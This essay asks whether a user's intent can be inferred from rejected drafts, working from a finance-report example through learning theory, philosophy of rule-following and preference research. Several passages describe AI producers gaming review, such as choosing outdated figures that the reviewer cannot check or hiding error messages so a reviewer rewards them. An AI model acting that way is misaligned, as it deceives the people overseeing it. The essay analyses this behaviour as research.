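# Can a user's intent be pinned down by rejecting outputs one at a time?

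## The question and a small worked case

Learning from rejection is a way to find out what people want when they cannot say it. A system offers an output, the person rejects or accepts it, and the system uses each rejection to choose what to offer next. Software engineers met this problem long before language models and call it "I'll know it when I see it", or IKIWISI. *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change* (Boehm, 2000) lists it among the developments that had made software requirements harder to handle. A textbook chapter, *Risk reduction through prototyping*, gives a typical example in which an analyst asks a client what a new chemical-tracking system should do. The client cannot describe it, so the developers may have to guess and then be told to try again.

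People now go through the same loop with language models, the systems behind chat assistants. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested whether models could use the conversation so far to predict 1,136 real requests for changes to text or code. With five guesses per request, the best of eight models matched 47%. When the request introduced something new, the figure fell to 18%. Some of what users want does not appear in the conversation until they object to a draft. One user, for instance, wanted an e-mail to mention that the team's regular Monday meeting could host a training session, a fact that had not come up earlier.

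Suppose a finance manager asks a language model for a report on staff costs. She rejects the first three drafts in turn without giving a reason, then accepts the fourth and sends it to her board. What can we infer from these four responses about what she wanted?

The language model's only evidence is that the user rejected three drafts and accepted one. Anything more is inference, and a few terms help describe how far it can go. The *producer* proposes outputs. Here it is the language model, but it could be a recommender system or a program that writes programs. The *reviewer* accepts or rejects the outputs. Here that is the user, but it could be a hired rater or a second model. A *rejection* is a verdict that one output is not acceptable, with no reason given. If the reviewer also says what is wrong, the rejection is a *critique*.

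A *rule* is a complete account of which output is right for which input. The *candidate set* contains every rule consistent with all the verdicts so far. Learning theorists call it the version space, and *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) defines it in nearly the same words. The *intended set* contains the outputs that satisfy what the user wants, and the *accepted set* contains the outputs the reviewer would let pass. Much of the difficulty comes from cases where these two sets of outputs differ.

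### Eight kinds of draft

Suppose the manager's drafts can differ in only three ways. A draft is short or long, formal or plain, and has correct or incorrect figures. (The producer might have two sets of staff records and be unable to tell which is up to date.) That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of draft. The manager wants exactly one kind, a short, plain draft with correct figures. The producer knows that one kind is right but not which, so its candidate set starts with eight rules, one for each kind.

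A bare rejection rules out only the kind of draft the user has just seen. If she turns down a long, formal draft with the wrong figures, seven kinds remain possible, including three that share two of its faults. In the worst case, the right kind comes last, and the producer needs seven rejections to identify it. If it offers the kinds in random order, it gets three and a half rejections on average.

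Now suppose each rejection names one wrong feature. She looks at the same long, formal draft and says it is too long, which removes all four long kinds. The producer shortens it, and she says it is too formal, which leaves two kinds. She then says the figures are wrong, which leaves one. Three rejections are enough wherever the producer starts, and the average is one and a half, because each feature of a random first draft has an even chance of being wrong. Ordinary complaints often work this way. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a user who turns down a film by saying it should have been from the 90s, which rules out every film from any other decade.

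With n yes/no features there are 2ⁿ kinds, and the worst cases are 2ⁿ − 1 bare rejections against n rejections that name a fault. Ten features give 1,023 against 10. Twenty give 1,048,575 against 20. A cleverer order of drafts does not help with the larger number. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved this for a hidden string of n binary digits, which is the same puzzle. Her proof imagines an opponent who has not yet settled on a string and who answers no to every guess while at least two strings remain. Each no removes at most one string, and all the answers stay consistent with any string that is left, so the guesser cannot finish sooner. (Other sorts of rule and of question give very different counts.)

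Naming the fault works so well here partly because each feature has only two settings, so a manager who says "too long" has also said what the length should be. If each of the three features had five settings, there would be 125 kinds, and identifying the right one could take up to 124 bare rejections, 12 rejections that name a wrong feature, or 3 that also supply the right setting. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, found the same ordering for a hidden sequence of L steps with S options at each step. Their measure of difficulty grows like S^L when the feedback only indicates whether the whole sequence is right, S × L when it locates the first mistake, and L when it corrects that mistake.

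### When the reviewer cannot check the figures

So far the manager has seen every fault. If she instead reads the drafts but never the staff records, she cannot tell whether the figures are correct, and her verdict depends only on length and tone. The eight kinds of draft fall into four pairs whose members differ only in their figures, and she gives both members of a pair the same verdict. She accepts a short, plain draft whether its figures are correct or wrong. The intended set still holds one kind, but the accepted set now holds two. The producer could alternate between those two for a hundred rounds without a rejection.

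A producer that assumes she is a perfect reviewer can become certain of the wrong rule. If it happens to offer the short, plain draft with the wrong figures first, she accepts it, and the producer eliminates the other seven rules, including the correct one.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proved a general version of this for reviewers who compare pairs of outputs and see only part of what happened. Two different goals can give the same expected value to everything the reviewer observes. The reviewer then makes the same choices under both goals, so no number of comparisons can separate them, even for a learner that knows exactly how the reviewer forms beliefs. Partial observations can still be enough to identify the goal, as in another of the paper's examples.

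*Mayor* (Wong, 2026), a news story from New Zealand, gives a real example involving staff figures. A $435,000 report by the consulting firm Deloitte, released in November 2025, claimed that Wellington's city council had 330 excess staff. It later emerged that the firm had double-counted employees with vacant roles. Council papers gave 284 as a more accurate number, before allowing for other possible errors, and said that the report had overstated staffing costs by $21.5 million. The mayor says that AI wrote "large chunks" of the report; Deloitte stands by its conclusions. Whoever wrote it, 330 looks as plausible on the page as 284, and a reader can tell which is more accurate only by checking the employment data.

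### Where the rejections can end

When the manager stops saying no, the producer may have reached *identification*, meaning that only one candidate rule remains and it is correct. A producer who has identified the rule could write next quarter's report without her. Under Angluin's definition, the method must halt and name a rule, and its only guess must be exactly right.

The producer may also have found an output in the intended set while the rule remains unknown. Suppose the manager again sees everything but may not care about some of the features. For each feature, she demands one setting, demands the other, or is indifferent, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules. The first draft is short and plain with correct figures, and she accepts it. Eight rules remain possible, because for each feature she either wanted what she got or did not mind. The draft is right under all eight, but her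 acceptance does not show whether a formal draft would have served as well.

That is enough for a single report, and some researchers aim only for that. In Li and Jiang's model, the user has a fixed list of hidden requirements, and the algorithm succeeds when it reaches a region where every output meets all of them. The algorithm may finish with a requirement the user never had, as long as its outputs also meet the real ones.

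The remaining possibility is that the outputs merely fall in the accepted set. The manager says yes to the short, plain draft with the wrong figures just as to the correct one, and the process ends with the same list of verdicts. Xu and Nie's model accounts for this. It includes a component that checks candidate rules against the feedback, and a rule that passes has not been contradicted so far but has not been shown to be true.

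### Rejecting an output and rejecting a rule

The manager judged drafts, but the producer could instead have asked her whether a general instruction was right, such as "staff reports are short and plain, and take their figures from the payroll file". Angluin separates these two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether one item belongs to the unknown set. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a description of the whole set and asks whether it is correct. If the answer is no, it comes with a *counterexample*, an item that the description gets wrong.

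Her illustration uses pairs of poker hands, and the unknown set is all pairs in which the first hand beats the second. A membership query presents a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the answer is no. An equivalence query tests the rule that the first hand wins whenever it holds two or three cards of equal value. The answer is again no, and the twos against the jacks can serve as the counterexample, since the twos fit the rule but lose.

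With eight kinds of draft and one report to write, the two questions are equivalent, because each rule allows exactly one kind. They are no longer equivalent once the rule has to cover many inputs. Suppose the manager wants a short report when costs are within budget and a long one when they are not. After four quarters within budget, she has accepted four short reports, which fit both the correct rule and the rule "always short". In the first quarter over budget, she rejects a short report, and that quarter is the counterexample to "always short". Her earlier acceptances were sound, but they provided almost no information about what she wanted when costs were over budget.

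If the reviewer can judge a whole rule, accepting one would settle every quarter at once. The classical theory, as *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) restates it, assumes that the reviewer always recognizes an exactly correct rule and must accept it. Angluin herself doubted that a human expert could correctly judge whether a rule is exactly right. She suggested testing the rule on randomly drawn cases instead, which yields a rule that is probably close to right. A person working with a chat assistant can usually do less than the reviewer in the theory, because they judge one output at a time.

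### What the answer depends on

Whether rejection can reach the intent turns on four conditions, and the eight kinds of draft show why each one matters.

The counts of seven and three assume that the manager wants the same thing from the first draft to the last, because the producer never reconsiders a rule after striking it out. If she rejects a long draft on Monday and decides on Thursday, after reading several short ones, that she needs the detail after all, the producer has already discarded the right rule.

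The reviewer also has to see the faults, which depends on who the reviewer is and what they are shown. In July 2025, an Australian government department published a 237-page Deloitte report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to 1News' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed because the report credited a professor at his university with a book he had never heard of. Access to the right material can matter more than skill. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked a language model to review an answer saying that the cost of adding a second floor to a house could not be determined from the passages provided. The model found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it saw only the answer,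 but when it also saw the passages, it pointed to the price range in one of them. Across three reviewing models on one benchmark, the best score without the source was 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, and the worst score with the source was 0.775.

The producer also has to choose which drafts to show. For the manager who may be indifferent, eight rules are left after the first acceptance. Showing her the same kind of draft again teaches the producer nothing. A draft that changes only the tone leaves four rules whether she says yes or no, and two more such drafts, one for length and one for the figures, identify the rule. A draft that changes all three features at once will probably get a no, which leaves seven. Choosing well means keeping track of the candidate set, which can be too large to write out. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), on learning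 logical formulas about sequences of events from labelled examples, avoids listing the candidates by using a single logical formula whose solutions represent them all. Any choice of drafts burdens the user, because the producer already has one she likes and can learn the rule only by showing her others that she may not like.

Finally, the producer must not search for what the reviewer misses. When the manager cannot check the figures, a producer that picks at random between the two kinds of output that pass gets the figures wrong half the time. But suppose the outdated records are already available and the current ones take a day to obtain. Any process that rewards the producer only for acceptances, and penalizes it for the extra day, will favour the outdated records every time. In a similar case in Lang and Foote's paper, an AI assistant installing software can hide its error messages, and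 a reviewer who takes an empty log as a sign of success ends up rewarding it for hiding them.

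## What the user intends, and whether it exists before the outputs are seen

"What the manager wants" can mean several things, which pick out different drafts, and sometimes she may have no settled want until she has seen what the producer can offer. The example in which she wanted exactly one of eight possible kinds of draft, and wanted it before she saw any, leaves out both complications.

### Four drafts for one request

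Suppose a user asks for "a one-page report on staff costs for the board", which the board will use to decide which departments can hire next year. Draft A fits every salary in the company on one page in tiny type. It follows the literal instruction, but she would reject it. Draft B is clear, but its figures come from last year's records. She has not seen the records, so she accepts the draft, though she would reject it if she had. Draft C gives current figures, with totals by region. These hide the fact that her own department overspent on overtime, so she would accept the draft even if she were fully informed, but the board cannot use it to compare departments. Draft D gives totals by department, which the board needs, but she might well reject it because it would reveal the overspending.

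*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a longer list of things an AI system could follow: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Following instructions to the letter gives draft A, and Gabriel warns against this with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. An expressed intention is what the speaker meant by the words, which here includes that the page be readable. Revealed preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, and here they lead to draft B. Informed preferences are what the user would want if she were rational and knew the facts, and they lead to draft C. Interests are what is objectively good for her, and values concern what the system morally ought to do.

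None of the six is quite the purpose behind a request. Gabriel comes closest in a footnote on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who sees intentions as parts of larger plans that people leave incomplete and fill in later. In the manager's case, the larger plan is the hiring decision, and the manager may never have worked out what kind of staff-cost report that decision needs.

A rejection is behaviour, so it is most directly evidence of the user's revealed preferences, and through them of the accepted set. Gabriel argues against relying on revealed preferences alone, because people choose things that harm them, and someone who has had few opportunities may have learned to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences may be underspecified, meaning they do not settle the case at hand. Moving from revealed to informed preferences requires a theory of how the person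 would choose if she knew more, not just further observation. Gabriel describes this as a corrective filter over the preferences we observe. More information also does not improve anyone's aims, as draft C shows.

The intended set in the eight-draft example followed the informed standard, since the manager wanted correct figures even when she could not check them. The idea of a *hidden fault*, a defect that matters to the user but that she does not notice, would be contradictory without some such standard.

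The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021) as meaning that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". The definition concerns the system's aim, not its success. A producer that writes draft B because it mistakes last year's records for current ones is still intent-aligned, but one that picks the old records because they are quicker to get and will pass anyway is not. Both give the manager the same page, so her verdict on it cannot show which producer is intent-aligned. The definition also takes "what you want" as given, which turns out to be the harder part.

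### The pupil who adds two

Gabriel mentions that inferring what people want from their behaviour is technically difficult because, for any behaviour, many different goals would make it the best choice. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* raises a more general form of this problem.

*Wittgenstein on Going On* (Ginsborg, 2020) quotes section 185 at length. In it, a teacher has taught a pupil to continue number series on command. Told to add two, the pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil does not see the problem and answers, "But I went on in the same way!" Repeating the old examples does not help, since they fit what he did. He has understood the order as we would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000".

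The teacher can correct the pupil by saying "No, 1002", which eliminates the rule that changes at 1000 but not one that changes at 2000. A correction at 2000 still leaves the rule that changes at 3000. Any finite number of corrections leaves infinitely many possible rules, because one can take a rule that fits and change it at a number nobody has checked.

The same thing happens with a finite number of cases. Suppose the manager will need a report in each of forty quarters, the only question is whether it should be short or long, and any pattern of forty answers is a possible rule. After she has judged four quarters, 2³⁶ rules remain, or about 69 billion. For any later quarter, the report should be short under exactly half of those rules and long under the other half, so her verdicts give the producer no information about which she will want. To predict that, the producer needs some reason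 to favour certain rules over others before the verdicts come in.

Saul Kripke took the problem further in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now answers 125 to "68 + 57" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant *quaddition*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. The right answer would then be 5, and the person's previous sums can't settle which function they meant because they fit both.

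The sceptic grants the person perfect memory and full access to their own mind, so her doubt is not about missing evidence. She asks which fact in that mind makes it true that the person meant addition. Wittgenstein had made the same point in section 186, where he asks whether someone who gave the order "+2" also meant that the pupil should write 1868 after 1866. The person surely had no such thought. Similarly, the manager who wanted short reports had no thought about the quarter in which her company would buy a rival and double its staff. If nothing about her settles what she wanted in that case, the producer has no hidden answer to find, however many drafts it offers.

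Nelson Goodman described a similar puzzle about ordinary evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is *grue* if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations equally support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two statements imply different colors for an emerald first examined after t.

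Goodman argues that whether a word's definition needs a date depends on the language, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make it a trick. If "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) are the basic words, then the definition of "green" needs a date. A producer that prefers rules with short descriptions therefore has to choose a vocabulary first, and the verdicts it has collected cannot determine which one it should use.

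### What the replies give a producer

Most philosophers think people do mean addition, and they have proposed several facts that might make this true. Each proposal also suggests something a producer could use.

The simplest answer appeals to *dispositions*. A person means addition if they are disposed to answer with the sum. Critics object that nobody has any disposition about numbers too large to grasp. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass would break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody can take it there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could go there unchanged, whereas a person would need an impossibly large brain to grasp such numbers. This dispute hardly matters for a producer, since staff reports are finite. Errors are a bigger problem. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to "19 + 19", and if dispositions fix meaning, then 28 is correct. By the same reasoning,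 a manager who consistently approves outdated figures would want outdated figures.

The producer can therefore work out the accepted set from the user's dispositions, by modeling what she would say to each draft and testing the model against her next verdict. To reach the intended set, it must also correct for her mistakes. Jared Warren's version of the theory tries to do this by counting only answers from people who are sober, rested and clear-headed. The encyclopedia entry objects that no such list of conditions rules out every way of being wrong unless it already mentions what the person means. The manager, for example, could be well rested and still misjudge a draft because she doesn't have the payroll records in front of her.

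Another reply appeals to *shared practice*. On the proposal Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, we can say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially on easy sums. Critics argue that this is circular, because a practice is itself a matter of following norms. John McDowell, as Ginsborg presents him, thinks the sceptic wrongly assumes that a person always has to interpret a rule before following it. On his view, people who count by twos simply know that 1002 comes after 1000, because they take part in the practice. Whichever view is right, what other finance managers mean by "report" is good evidence of what this one means, and language models learn from an enormous record of such usage. This evidence is weakest where a user departs from common usage, or where common usage is divided.

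The remaining reply is that some rules are simpler or more natural than others. David Lewis held that adding is a better candidate for what someone means than quadding, because quadding is "worse by a disjunction", meaning that it does one thing in some cases and another in the rest. James Shaw has defended a version that appeals only to the most regular and uniform way of continuing. Goodman instead held that we project "green" and not "grue" because people have made many more generalizations with "green" in the past.

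Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness could cover both colours and mathematical functions. Crispin Wright objects that people know what they mean without working out which hypothesis is simplest. That may count against simplicity as an account of meaning, but a producer cannot look into the manager's mind and has to infer what the manager wants. After four accepted short reports, a producer that ranks rules by simplicity will favour "always short" over the billions of irregular patterns. Training builds some such ranking into a language model, whether or not anyone chose it. Ranking by simplicity does not guarantee the right rule, though. The manager who wanted long reports when costs went over budget had a more complicated rule than "always short", and a producer that trusted simplicity would have gone wrong in the first quarter over budget.

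Ginsborg's own reading needs no rule. The pupil's teachers train him to copy numerals and continue patterns before he learns any expression such as "+2", so she argues that going on in the same way is more basic than applying a rule. On her reading, his 1004 is wrong because it does not fit what he wrote before. A producer can similarly make the next report like the accepted ones, and this works as long as it judges likeness as the user does.

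Two other philosophers in this debate suggest that a user's intent may not be complete before she judges the outputs. Wright proposes that what a person intends depends on their own best judgement of what they intend. George Wilson holds that what we mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". Alexander Miller objects that Wilson's view falls to the same sceptical challenge it was meant to avoid. But if either Wright or Wilson is even partly right about staff reports, the manager is deciding what she wants when she gives some of her verdicts, not just reporting it.

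### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists have run experiments on whether people have preferences before they are asked about them. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by Slovic, argues that people often form their preferences while answering.

Much of his evidence comes from gambles. At the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered visitors a choice between two bets. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth nine chips on average. People chose the two about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even when people had chosen the safer bet, they priced the long shot higher 87%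 of the time.

Which bet these people preferred depended on whether they were asked to choose or to name a price. Slovic and his colleagues traced much of the effect to the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amounts at stake and away from the odds. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Asking for a yes-or-no verdict also differs from asking for a score out of ten, so a producer cannot assume that both would put four drafts in the same order. In a later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic warn that people build preferences from the cues around them even when those cues mislead. Someone reviewing drafts gets most of these cues from the drafts themselves.

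The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result. They listed thirteen ways it might be an artefact, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted in their own experiments. Another team still found a substantial number after raising the stakes and giving the two bets different average values. The reversals disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This partly supports the critics, since people can evidently come to have consistent preferences. But the penalties may have created the consistency rather than uncovered preferences that had been there from the start. A person reviewing drafts also makes repeated choices, but isn't penalised for inconsistency.

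In experiments by Simon and colleagues (2008), people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to their earlier level, after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The researchers concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But the decision had not entirely replaced people's earlier preferences, since they later returned to them.

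*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests a way to accept both halves. It describes preferences as constructed from a person's values, norms and reasons, which makes them evidence about those things but a poor target in themselves. The manager may decide on tone only when she sees a formal draft, but she could have had her reason, that the board members skim, for years. A producer that learned this reason could still use it if she changed her mind about tone, and would have some guidance in the quarter when the company buys its rival.

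### People grading a language model's outputs

The gamblers could at least see everything about their options. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studies a task much closer to rejecting drafts. It presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic tests for a language model's outputs. A model suggests criteria, such as a limit on length, and the developer edits the list. A model then writes several candidate tests for each criterion while the developer grades outputs one at a time with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen keeps the tests that agree best with these grades. It counts an output with a thumbs-up as meeting every criterion.

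Nine practitioners, all with experience building products on language models, tried it. The model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now several generations old. For each of 100 tweets, it had to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things, without treating hashtags as names. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

The nine participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading the outputs was how they found out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another noticed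 that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike" and had to decide whether this was acceptable, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Users can also state the same criterion and mean different things by it. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags, but one meant that a name appearing as a hashtag should be left out of the answer entirely, while another wanted "Nike" in the answer without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same test, which looked for the symbol and matched only one participant's grades. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 how well the tests agreed with their grades, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6, with an average of 3.8.

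Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were fitting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs would keep coming. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep raising the question of what a rule requires. Their evidence is thin for so strong a conclusion, since it comes from nine people in single sessions, most of them working on a task that the researchers had chosen. Someone sorting a stranger's tweets has little reason to know in advance what they want, while the manager has more reason to because she has to face her board.

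A follow-up study makes it harder to attribute the drift to the borrowed task. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists and ordinary users to write criteria for three tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching, first from the prompt alone and then after reading an output. They had five language models do the same. The criteria drifted again, even among people with professional training. But the specialists often wrote fact-based criteria from the prompt alone, so part of their standard existed before they saw any output. After reading an output, they added criteria in response to errors, while ordinary users responded more to gaps.

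Criteria from all three sources also became more alike in the second round, because all of them had begun to describe features of the output shown. If that output had had different features, the criteria might have converged differently. Szymanski and colleagues warn that models that write criteria this way may reinforce the errors in a flawed output.

Even stable criteria may not form a complete rule. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for scoring large sets of texts, starts from Shankar's finding and points out that criteria discovered through examples must still combine into rules that account for every input. A reviewer can know that she dislikes jargon and wants totals by department, but may not have decided which matters more when a draft cannot satisfy both.

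### Discovering a want, changing one's mind, settling for less

If the manager rejects a long draft on Monday and accepts a similar one on Thursday, at least three different histories could explain the two decisions.

She may have realized on Tuesday, when she read a short draft, that the board could not reach its decision without the detail. In that case, she already needed the detail on Monday and would have said so if she had thought about it. Monday's rejection was then a mistake about what she already wanted, and the producer should disregard it.

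Or she may have changed her mind because the chair asked on Wednesday for a fuller account. A short report that was right on Monday would then be wrong on Thursday. Her old rejection was accurate when she gave it, but it no longer applies, and neither do any other verdicts based on the same wish for brevity.

She may also have accepted the long draft on Thursday because she had given up. It was late in the day, and the short drafts were all worse in other respects. In that case, Monday's rejection still describes what she wants, and Thursday's acceptance is misleading. *Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of eight experienced users interviewed sometimes gets an output that is "90% right" and is scared to ask for changes in case the model spoils the rest. Accepting an output for that reason shows what the person expects from another round at least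 as much as what they want.

The EvalGen participants seem to have done more than one of these things. Adding a criterion after seeing a new kind of fault looks like discovery. The decision about "Nike" fits Wilson's description better, because the question was new and the participant had to settle it. Relaxing "all proper nouns" to "most" could mean deciding that the rule was too strict, or giving up on the model meeting it. One participant twice gave a thumbs-down to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so those rejections did not reflect even what the participant thought at the time.

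A producer that strikes out a rule at the first contradiction has no protection against any of this. It could instead keep every rule that at most one verdict contradicts. With eight kinds of draft and bare rejections, it would then need up to fourteen rejections instead of seven, because the manager has to reject each of the seven wrong kinds twice. This would protect it against one mistaken verdict, but not against the manager changing her mind after five verdicts, because all five may then be out of date.

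Ordinary verdicts are not enough to tell the histories apart. The producer can ask the user, or show her an old draft again, perhaps after some time, since the shifts that Simon and colleagues measured had faded within a week. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a similar check in a study of AI-generated research ideas. The researchers tuned a system to people's ratings from one round, then had the same people rate its new ideas in a second round, along with control ideas they had rated before. If a person rated the control ideas a point higher the second time, the researchers subtracted a point from that person's ratings of the new ideas. Without this correction, greater leniency would look like an improvement in the system.

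### Converging on a target that moves

If the manager forms her wants as she reads, the producer cannot converge on a rule she had from the start. It might still reach what Goodman described for logic and John Rawls later named *reflective equilibrium*. People have rules about which inferences are valid and intuitions about particular inferences. When the two clash, they revise whichever they are less sure of, until the rules and intuitions fit together. The manager could do the same with her rule that "reports are short" and her verdict on a long draft she likes. The process ends when she has a rule she accepts and no verdict she wants to take back.

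She has considered the rule as well as the drafts, so she has done more than run out of objections. This still isn't identification, which requires a correct rule that does not depend on the procedure. Another series of drafts might have led her to a different rule that was just as stable and just as much her own. Goodman thought that nothing more than this kind of stability was available in logic, but centuries of argument have tested the rules of logic far more thoroughly than an afternoon with six drafts can test hers.

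When a user's wants keep changing, the producer can aim to stay close behind them, and how close depends on how fast it learns compared with how fast they change. In the example with eight kinds of draft, suppose that the manager's preferred kind changes after every five verdicts and that the producer knows when this happens. With bare rejections, the producer may need seven rejections to find the right kind, so in the worst case it never catches up. If each rejection names a wrong feature, it needs at most three, so at least the last two drafts in every five are right.

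## What one rejection says about what the user prefers

The more a producer learns from each verdict, the better it can keep up with what the user wants. How much it learns varies widely, depending mostly on how likely the user was, beforehand, to accept the output.

### Measuring a rejection in bits

Information theorists measure the information in an answer in *bits*. An answer that halves the possibilities provides one bit, and an answer that leaves a quarter of them provides two. Suppose the producer thinks an output has probability p of being right, and the user's verdicts are reliable. A rejection eliminates every rule under which the output would have been right. Those rules had a total probability of p, so the remaining rules had 1 − p, and the rejection provides −log₂(1 − p) bits. Similarly, an acceptance provides −log₂ p bits. The average information per verdict is the sum of these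 two figures, each weighted by the probability of its verdict.

| Chance that the output is right | Bits from a rejection | Bits from an acceptance | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.125 | 0.19 | 3.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Rejecting a draft that the producer expected the user to reject provides almost no information. If the producer gave the draft a 1% chance of being accepted (p = 0.01), the rules that survive the rejection already had 99% of the probability, and it takes about 69 such rejections to provide one bit. Rejecting a draft that the producer was 90% sure of provides over 200 times as much information as rejecting one with a 1% chance.

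A producer learns most per verdict, on average, when the probability of acceptance, p, is 0.5. It learns less from drafts it is sure the user will accept. At p = 0.9, nine verdicts in ten are acceptances worth 0.15 bits each. Moving p away from 0.5 makes one answer more common but less informative, and the other more informative but too rare to make up the loss.

When the manager wants exactly one of eight kinds of draft, her first rejection provides 0.19 bits of information. Each rejection makes the remaining kinds more likely, so the next one provides more, and the seventh provides a full bit. Together the seven provide three bits, the amount needed to identify one kind out of eight. If drafts differ on ten yes/no features, there are 1,024 kinds, and the first rejection provides 0.0014 bits of the ten needed.

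For the manager who may be indifferent to some features, a second draft that changes only the tone has an even chance of passing, so her verdict provides one bit of information. A draft that changes all three features has a one-in-eight chance of passing, and her verdict provides 0.54 bits on average. Bits measure only how much the producer's beliefs have changed, so if the candidate set never included the right rule, the producer can collect enough bits to settle on one rule and still be wrong.

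### What a threshold leaves out

So far we have treated each output as either right or wrong, but people usually like some acceptable outputs more than others. Economists represent this with a *utility function*, which assigns each output x a number u(x) for how much the person values it. In the simplest model, the reviewer accepts x if u(x) is at least some threshold t and rejects it otherwise.

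Suppose the manager would give the short, plain draft with correct figures 9 out of 10, the formal version of it 7, and the long, plain version 6. She accepts any draft she would score 6 or higher, and only these three qualify. If the producer starts with the long, plain version, she accepts it and the process ends with a draft three points below the best. If the producer offers the drafts in random order, the best one comes before the other two acceptable ones only a third of the time.

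Asking her to judge all eight kinds would not solve this. She would say yes to three and no to five, and would give the same verdicts if her scores of 9 and 6 were swapped. More generally, any function that is at least t on the outputs she accepts and below t on the rest predicts the same verdicts as u. Her verdicts can therefore reveal at most which outputs clear the threshold. Without ties, there are 40,320 ways to rank eight drafts, and 720 of them are consistent with a full set of verdicts. Each of the three accepted drafts comes first in 240 of those.

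The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people often *satisfice*, meaning they set a standard and take the first option that meets it, because finding the best option would take more time and attention than they have. If the manager is satisficing and has no further interest in the report, the long, plain draft is a success. But she may not have known that a 9 was possible, and she would have said "yes" either way.

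### Asking for more than a verdict

*Preference elicitation* is the study of what to ask people in order to make good decisions for them. Verdicts don't show which acceptable draft the manager likes best, so the producer can also show her two drafts and ask which she prefers. Two comparisons are enough to find the best of her three acceptable drafts, and k − 1 are enough for k drafts. But someone can prefer one of two useless drafts, so the producer still needs at least one verdict to know whether the winner is good enough to send.

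The producer also has to decide when to stop asking. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and others developed one method, which uses *minimax regret*. The regret of a choice is how much worse it is than the best available option. The producer doesn't know the user's utility function, so it works out the largest regret each option could have under any function that fits her answers. It then recommends the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

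Suppose the producer is considering three drafts and has narrowed the manager's top priority to either brevity or detail.

| Draft | Value if she wants brevity | Value if she wants detail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Three pages | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Ten pages | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The producer should recommend three pages, although that is not the best draft under either possibility. If a loss of one point is tolerable, it can stop there without learning which possibility is true. If not, it needs to ask a question that will reduce the largest regret. With a threshold of 6, the user would accept all three drafts under both possibilities, so her verdict on any of them would not help. Asking her to choose between one page and ten would show which possibility is true.

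Viappiani and colleagues at the University of Toronto extended the method to features that users define for themselves. For example, a manager might want a "readable" report, but the producer doesn't know what she counts as readable. Their system tries to learn only enough about the definition to make a good decision, so it doesn't need to ask about borderline cases that wouldn't change the recommendation.

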